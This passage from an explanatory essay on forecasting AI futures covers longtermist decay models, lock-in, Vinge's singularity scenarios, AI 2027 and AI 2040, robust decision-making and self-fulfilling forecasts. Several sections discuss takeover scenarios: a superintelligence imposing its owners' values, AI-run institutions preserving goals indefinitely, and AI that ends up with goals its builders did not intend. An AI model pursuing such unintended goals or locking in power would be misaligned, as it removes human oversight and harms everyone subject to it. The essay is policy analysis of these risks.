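| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.0045% | 37% |

At a rate of 0.01, an improvement of two percentage points shrinks to 0.7 points after a century and to less than a ten-thousandth of a point after a thousand years. Tarsney starts this decay a thousand years from now, since he assumes that people can trace effects in more detail before then. A singularity could make the decay start much sooner and also speed it up. If a century's worth of events that cancel the effect happened every year, r would rise from 0.01 to 1, and only 37 percent of the effect would remain after one year.

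*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a similar formula to estimate the value of speeding up science. It assumes a fixed chance each year that the world leaves the current "epistemic regime", in which past trends are a useful guide to the effects of policy. If that chance were 2 percent, a policy's expected effects 50 years from now would get 36 percent of their full weight. Forecasters would be less sure how the policy affects people living then, though those people matter as much as people alive today. The policy may well keep affecting people after the regime ends, whereas in Tarsney's model a nullifying event ends the effect.

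Tarsney's purpose was to test longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. As the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* explains, he compared two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programs in poor countries would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics might avert a catastrophe that would end civilization. To estimate the second effect, he assumed that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, it could raise its chances by one percentage point. A million dollars pays for about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours that people will work in that time, so its share of the improvement is

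0.01 × 20,000 / 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

or one chance in 50 trillion. This is deliberately pessimistic. Todd estimated in 2017 that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies an effect five million times larger.

The published version of Tarsney's paper, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), finds that the research still has the higher expected value if civilization eventually spreads to other stars and r is below about 0.000135 a year. At that rate, half of an effect remains after about 5,100 years. Tarsney concludes that people who multiply probabilities by payoffs have a robust case for acting for the sake of the far future. But on some reasonable assumptions the case rests on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs, and many people would refuse to bet on those. The difference between 50 and 52 percent is a trillion times larger than the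 effect he assumes for his donor. An ordinary donor can't expect to have that much influence, though a government or a leading AI company might.

Nobody knows the true value of r, and this uncertainty raises the chance that an effect will last above what the average rate would imply. If r is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001, an effect's chance of surviving for a thousand years is 0.0045 percent at the higher rate and 90 percent at the lower one. Its overall chance is the average of the two, about 45 percent. Averaging the rates instead gives about 0.005, which wrongly implies a chance of only 0.6 percent.

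### How lock-in would change the sum

People could have far more influence over the distant future if r fell sharply soon after they acted. Lock-in, a state of the world that is very hard to change once reached, would cause such a fall. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill, in work on path dependence for Forethought, argued that coming technology could make some outcomes last extraordinarily long. Values and institutions have drifted in the past partly because people die and their successors think differently. An institution run by AI systems could keep the same goals for as long as it copied them accurately. Rulers might stop aging, and the designers of new minds could choose what those minds value.

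Accurate copying is the easiest part of this to believe. Suppose each copy of a stored goal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption each year. If an institution keeps three copies and corrects any copy that differs from the other two, it loses the goal only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about three in a million. With five copies, the chance is about one in 100 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a fault in the software that compares them could corrupt all of them.

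The next table shows the chance that an effect survives if r is 0.01 for the next 50 years and lock-in then reduces r to 0.00001. In the last column, the chance of lock-in is only 10 percent, and otherwise r stays at 0.01.

| Years from now | No lock-in | Certain lock-in | 10% chance of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% | 60% | 6% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 55% | 5.5% |

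Even a 10 percent chance of lock-in makes an effect more than a thousand times as likely to last a thousand years. Bostrom's track hypothesis describes an extreme form of lock-in, in which the values of the first superintelligence determine the world's final state.

However, lock-in preserves an effect only if the effect helps determine which state becomes permanent. A country might spend 30 years making its courts fairer, only for a company elsewhere to build a superintelligence and impose its owners' values on everyone. That lock-in would be a nullifying event for the country's reforms, but it would preserve the influence of anyone who had persuaded the owners to adopt better values the year before.

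### Doubts about lock-in

The first emperor of China expected his dynasty to last ten thousand generations, but it lasted 15 years. He had no machines to carry out his wishes after his death, so his failure is weak evidence about AI. It is still a reason to doubt anyone who says a regime will last forever.

Copying a goal exactly may not be enough to preserve it, because somebody still has to apply it to new situations. Yudkowsky warned in 1998 that an order to serve humans would fail if "humans" could come to mean robots. A fast-changing world would produce many borderline cases, such as a copy of a human brain running on a computer, and each decision about them could move the goal a little further from its original meaning.

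Rivals could also prevent lock-in. In the 1998 exchange, Sandberg noted that the United States had nuclear weapons first but could not control their development worldwide. To dominate everyone, the owner of a new technology would have to be far ahead, detect every competing project and be willing to risk desperate counterattacks. He thought this unlikely for superintelligence, because competing groups and early prototypes would exist before anyone built it. A six-month lead would matter more if AI went from human-level to far superhuman in a week than if it took 20 years. Several powers might also lock in an agreement, if each could check that the others were keeping to it.

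Threats that nobody has thought of are harder to rule out, even for a civilization spread over so many stars that no war or asteroid could reach all of it. Tarsney points out that people 200 years ago could not have imagined any of the dangers that most worry us today, including nuclear war and superintelligent AI. Our failure to imagine what could overturn a locked-in world is therefore only weak evidence that nothing could.

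These are reasons to think lock-in is less likely, but it would still matter unless it were very unlikely. Even if the chance of lock-in were one in a thousand, an effect would be about 14 times as likely to last a thousand years as it would be with no chance of lock-in. A longer-lasting effect is not necessarily better, though. The researcher who could not tell whether a project would help or harm would have no more reason to pursue it after learning that its effects would last ten thousand years.

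## How can anyone plan without a reliable forecast?

Someone who cannot tell whether a project would help or harm still has to decide whether to start it. Oil companies, armies and water agencies face the same problem, and they have developed ways of planning that don't depend on a single forecast. Their planners ask what could happen and which choices would turn out tolerably in most of those cases. They still need a rough idea of how each choice changes the outcome, because otherwise they would have no basis for choosing.

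### Three futures and their warning signs

In scenario planning, people write several detailed stories of how the future could go, decide what they would do in each, and list early signs of which one is coming. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote a scenario in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. When this happened in October 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about how to respond.

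In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) recommended this approach and warned against trusting any trend extrapolation or "single grand projection". In 1998 he had divided the future into three scenarios: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognize), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) said a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended.

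For the first scenario, Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it was obvious all along that no singularity could happen. The analyst might cite a law that Vinge made up, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under this law, going from a thousand units of computing power to a million would only double what software could do, and going from a million to a billion would increase it by only half.

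Vinge suggested signs for telling the scenarios apart, most of them in 1998. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he added another sign, falling demand for better hardware, which he expected if nobody could write software that used it.

| Sign | What it points to | State of things in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for better hardware falls | No singularity | The opposite: companies are spending enormous sums on data centers |
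| The most powerful software comes from methods resembling biology, not step-by-step engineering | Singularity | Yes: companies train neural networks |
| Leading research groups do not run badly short of scientists and engineers | Singularity | Partly: AI speeds up research at the leading AI companies |
| Technological unemployment lasts | Singularity | Not yet |

The last sign comes from Vinge's 1993 essay. He expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work until predictions of "true technological unemployment" came true. In 1998 he specified that the unemployment had to persist, and that jobs moving to new sectors would not count. HRD America reported a US unemployment rate of 4.0 percent for November 2026. In the same month, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy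 had added 4.4 million jobs. So far, this looks more like the movement between sectors that Vinge excluded, though AI may be one cause of the white-collar decline.

A sign is useful only if it is much more likely in one scenario than in another. Vinge noted that some large software projects would fail even on the way to a singularity. Someone might start out thinking a singularity is 50 percent likely. If such failures were 90 percent likely without a singularity ahead and 80 percent likely with one, seeing them would lower that estimate only to 47 percent. If biological methods were 20 percent likely to succeed without a singularity ahead and 80 percent likely with one, their success would raise the original estimate to 80 percent.

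Watching for signs fails if a hard takeoff has no obvious precursors, which is when a warning would be most valuable. The list of scenarios can also omit what ends up happening. In September 1998, Vinge ranked his bets in this order: a very hard takeoff from networks of tiny computers, no singularity, enhanced human intelligence, and a gradual merging of people and machines. Large neural networks trained in data centers were not among the four. He admitted in 2005 that scenarios do not cover "the space of all surprises".

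### Porter's matrix

Mitchell Porter, an Australian writer who took part in the 1998 exchange, proposed a more systematic way to find missing scenarios. A planner collects every scenario people have suggested, including those without a singularity, and looks for the assumptions on which they differ. The planner then turns each assumption into a question and makes each question one axis of a matrix. Each cell represents one combination of answers, and an empty cell is a scenario that nobody has worked out.

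A planner might ask whether a takeoff will be hard or soft, whether one group or many will control the AI, and whether the AI will have the goals its builders intended. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight scenarios. People have written many stories about a hard takeoff in which one group's AI has the wrong goals, but far fewer about a soft takeoff in which many groups' AI systems all work as intended and their owners want incompatible things.

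The matrix soon becomes too large to use. Ten questions with three answers each give 59,049 (3¹⁰) cells, and at an hour per cell a planner would need about 28 working years to go through them. Some combinations are impossible and can be removed, but the matrix doesn't show which of the others deserve attention. It also cannot include a question that nobody has thought to ask.

Planners today use a similar method, called morphological analysis, and usually reduce the result to a few scenarios. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from a European think tank, has five, built mainly on two questions: whether using AI to automate AI research will bring rapid progress, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones will develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings and lists its assumptions, so a reader who rejects an assumption knows which scenarios to set aside.

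### AI 2027 and AI 2040

A planner can also concentrate on a single scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, deciding what would follow from each before writing the next. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They later wrote a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. They aimed for accuracy but called the task impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war would go.

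*AI 2027* expresses much more confidence in the early part of its forecast than in the rest. It says the forecast through 2026 relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research, which makes everything less predictable. In the story, AI goes within that year from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. *AI 2027* says this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The slow end would be a soft takeoff, but even the fast end is much slower than the hard takeoff Vinge described.

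In the scenario, by late 2026 AI has taken some jobs and created others, the stock market has risen 30 percent that year, and 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington. The claim about jobs looks right. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimated that construction jobs tied to data centers were 319,000 above trend. But the claim was so vague that almost any mix of gains and losses would have fit it.

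The AI Futures Project followed this with *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Companies have to make all their AI research public, which lets dozens of them catch up with the leaders and lets governments see whether anyone is cheating. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the two governments act (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The AI Futures Project calls this course Plan A and recommends it without predicting that governments will adopt it. The scenario does predict what would follow if they did, so it is a long conditional forecast.

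The condition is demanding, because *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains that America "makes only good choices" in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would and sometimes try to thwart it. According to Timewell, a Japanese company's website, the authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and consider one of their four alternatives, Plan D, the most likely at 25 to 50 percent. A plan can be worth recommending at those odds, but governments also need to know what would happen if they adopted half of it, or if a president abandoned it in 2034.

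### What a scenario can show

Writing a scenario is a good way to find mistakes in a plan. Larsen (2026) complained in *Plan A* that most proposals for handling an intelligence explosion are abstract enough to fit many futures, which can hide difficulties and contradictions. Suppose a treaty relies on inspectors to count AI chips. Someone who writes the story month by month has to say who trains the inspectors, and may find that the treaty needs them two years before they will be ready.

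A scenario that runs smoothly is weaker evidence, because its author also decides how everyone else reacts. It shows at most that one careful person found no contradiction under the chosen assumptions, not that the events are likely. Readers tend to forget this because added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. The average answer was 0.14 percent. Other forecasters, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, gave 0.47 percent, although this cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

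People can still measure real events against an improbable scenario. Kokotajlo checks whether events are broadly following *AI 2027*, estimates how fast they are moving compared with the story, and stretches the remaining timeline to match. This works as long as the world goes through roughly the same stages in the same order.

### A policy that does tolerably everywhere

Scenario planners usually stop at a handful of futures. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision-making for cases in which experts disagree about the probabilities or even about how the system works. Robert Lempert and two colleagues described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). It has four steps:

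1. List the possible policies, the uncertainties and the measures of success.
2. Use a computer model to work out how each policy would do in hundreds or thousands of futures, without saying how likely any of them is.
3. Find out what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. Change the policy to deal with those failures, and test it again.

RAND researchers tried this with a water agency in Southern California. They found that its plan would fail mainly if rainfall declined, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced the agency's imported water, all at the same time. The agency could then prepare for that combination and watch for it without having to estimate how likely it was.

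The next table applies the idea to AI by scoring three policies in each of Vinge's three futures. The scores, out of 100, are invented. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how far a policy's score falls below the best score for that future. The expected scores are based on a 60 percent chance of no singularity, 30 percent of a soft takeoff and 10 percent of a hard one.

| Policy | No singularity | Soft takeoff | Hard takeoff | Expected score | Largest regret |
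|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build AI as fast as possible | 100 (0) | 90 (0) | 0 (60) | 87 | 60 |
| Build it with strict safety checks | 80 (20) | 85 (5) | 40 (20) | 77.5 | 20 |
| Halt development | 50 (50) | 50 (40) | 60 (0) | 51 | 50 |

Building as fast as possible has the best expected score, but people would regret it badly after a hard takeoff. Strict checks are not the best policy in any single future, but their worst-case regret is by far the smallest. They also have the best expected score if the chance of a hard takeoff is between about 27 and 61 percent and the other two futures keep the same odds relative to each other. Two people who put that chance at 30 and 60 percent could therefore both choose strict checks while still disagreeing about how likely a hard takeoff is.

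Choosing the policy with the smallest worst regret can have strange results, however. Suppose somebody adds a fourth policy, destroying all advanced computer chips, that scores 10 in the first two futures and 100 in the third, a hard takeoff. The best possible score for a hard takeoff then rises from 60 to 100. This raises the largest regret for strict checks to 60, while the largest for halting stays at 50. A planner following the rule would now choose halting, only because of an added policy that hardly anyone would choose. RAND's analysts reduce this problem by using several measures of success and looking at the whole pattern of failures.

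A more basic difficulty is that the scores are invented. Each score is a forecast of how a policy would turn out in some future, and a model for calculating the scores can be tested much better for a water supply than for a superintelligence. Futures left out of the table also have no influence on the choice. Robust decision-making doesn't require agreed probabilities, but it still requires a model of what people's actions would do.

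### Waiting, and choosing what comes first

If people expect to learn more, they can favor actions they can reverse. A company that publishes its AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can't take them back. If publishing is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 or a harm of 20, publishing now is worth −5 on average, and never publishing is worth 0. If the company waits a year and finds out which it would be, it can publish only in the good case. That plan is worth 5 on average, minus whatever the company loses by waiting.

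The same reasoning can count against parts of Plan A. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a commenter argued that great uncertainty favors plans that people can change later. Publishing all research is hard to undo, since nobody can make it secret again. A secret project can't be fully undone either, because the public can't get back the years in which it might have objected.

Waiting can also be the wrong choice. In the example, a delay that costs 7 is worse than deciding never to publish, and a delay that teaches the company nothing brings only a loss. Meanwhile, patients may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and a less careful rival may get ahead. Some options also expire. For example, two countries may find it easier to agree on limits while neither knows which of them will lead. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described the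 general problem in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects. By the time they do, it has become hard to change.

Another approach is to influence which technology arrives first. In 2002 Bostrom proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, a strategy he called differential technological development. This requires less foresight than predicting dates. If a dangerous technology arrives two years before the defense against it, and each unprotected year brings a 5 percent chance of disaster, the total chance is almost 10 percent. Getting the defense ready two years sooner removes that risk whether the danger arrives in 2030 or 2050.

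Vinge wanted enhanced human intelligence to develop early for a similar reason. He thought a ban on research would probably fail, but that tools for making people smarter might let researchers keep up as events approached a runaway, and so make a soft takeoff more likely. His friend Mike Gannis objected that human brains carry millions of years of "bloody baggage", whereas people could design machines without it. Vinge agreed that this was a real danger, and proposed making the research public and spreading its benefits widely. As their disagreement shows, this approach still requires knowing which technology is safer to have first.

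### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People who plan around a forecast may also make it come true or prevent it from doing so. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "self-fulfilling prophecy" to a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In one of his examples, a student who is convinced he will fail an exam spends more time worrying than studying, and then fails. Merton contrasted such cases with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. A forecast can also prove false because people act on it, as when drivers avoid a road they hear will be jammed.

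This might seem to make correct public forecasts of human affairs impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic forecasts, independently showed that it does not. Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a poll, but some voters prefer an underdog, so every published point above 50 costs the candidate a quarter of a point. If P is the published forecast, the result is

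V = 60 − 0.25 × (P − 50)

Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if no forecast were published, but loses a quarter of a point for each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate will get only 57.5%. The pollster can forecast correctly by accounting for this reaction and publishing 58%, since 60 − 0.25 × 8 = 58.

There is always a forecast that stays correct after people react to it if the outcome has fixed limits, such as 0 and 100 percent, and changes smoothly with the forecast. On a graph of the outcome against the published forecast, the curve starts at or above the line where the two are equal and ends at or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the line somewhere. To find that point, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

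Reactions to AI forecasts may change abruptly at a threshold. For example, governments might ignore any published risk of disaster below 10 percent and impose a ban at 10 percent or more. If the risk is 20 percent without a ban and 1 percent with one, any forecast of 10 percent or more will be too high and any lower forecast will be too low, so no published number can be correct. If governments instead reacted gradually, so that each percentage point in the forecast lowered the risk by one point from 20 percent, a forecast of 10 percent would be correct.

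More than one forecast can also be correct. If investors will pay for an enormous data center only when they expect others to pay too, either a forecast that the builders will finish it or a forecast that they won't could come true if investors believed it. A widely trusted forecaster would then be choosing the outcome as much as predicting it.

### What this means for published AI dates

Publishing a forecast date for superintelligence can hasten or delay its arrival. Suppose superintelligence would arrive at the start of 2032 if investors kept expecting it in 2040, and would arrive one year sooner for every four years that a forecast brought their expectation forward. Publishing a forecast of 2032 would then attract enough money to bring the arrival forward to 2030. The only forecast that would come true is about a third of the way through 2029. But a near date might also persuade governments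 to slow development, which would delay the arrival. Since nobody knows which reaction would be stronger, nobody can calculate the correct forecast as Simon's pollster could.

Readers may also react in ways that forecasters don't want. In a discussion of *AI 2027* on LessWrong, a commenter argued that if China's leaders believed the scenario, they should probably blockade Taiwan at once, because a blockade was the only fast way to reduce America's lead in chips. People also often react to a simplified version of a forecast. The AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had presented its most likely year as a confident prediction.

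In August 2026, the group's forecasters decided to give dates only for a world in which AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows AI down, that won't make their forecasts wrong, but nobody will be able to check them, because nobody will see how fast development would have gone otherwise. Any successful warning has this problem. If *AI 2027* helps to prevent the race it describes, its later chapters will look like failed predictions, and only a comparison with what would otherwise have happened could show that they were useful.

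### A public that votes, buys and works

People surveyed about how AI will affect society are predicting something that their own choices will partly determine. A parent who says that few children will have AI tutors in 2035 may be reporting an intention not to use one. Such answers can help predict what happens, as voters' expectations help predict elections. They can also be self-fulfilling if companies read them and cancel their products.

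Career choices are especially sensitive to forecasts. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. If students had avoided radiology as a result of his forecast, the shortage might have pushed hospitals to rely on AI sooner, which would have helped the forecast come true. It might instead have raised radiologists' pay until students came back, which would have worked against the forecast.

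Individual buyers and voters have almost no effect on when superintelligence arrives, but large numbers of them can change what companies and governments do. Scenarios tend to give the public little to do. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, noticed that even governments play a small part in *AI 2027*, where they mostly help companies build infrastructure, tighten security and eventually negotiate treaties. That may be a fair prediction of how passive governments will be, but it is a poor assumption for a voter deciding whether to support a law on AI, who needs to know what would happen with and without the law. A single forecast date doesn't help the voter compare those outcomes, because it already includes a guess about how the public will vote.
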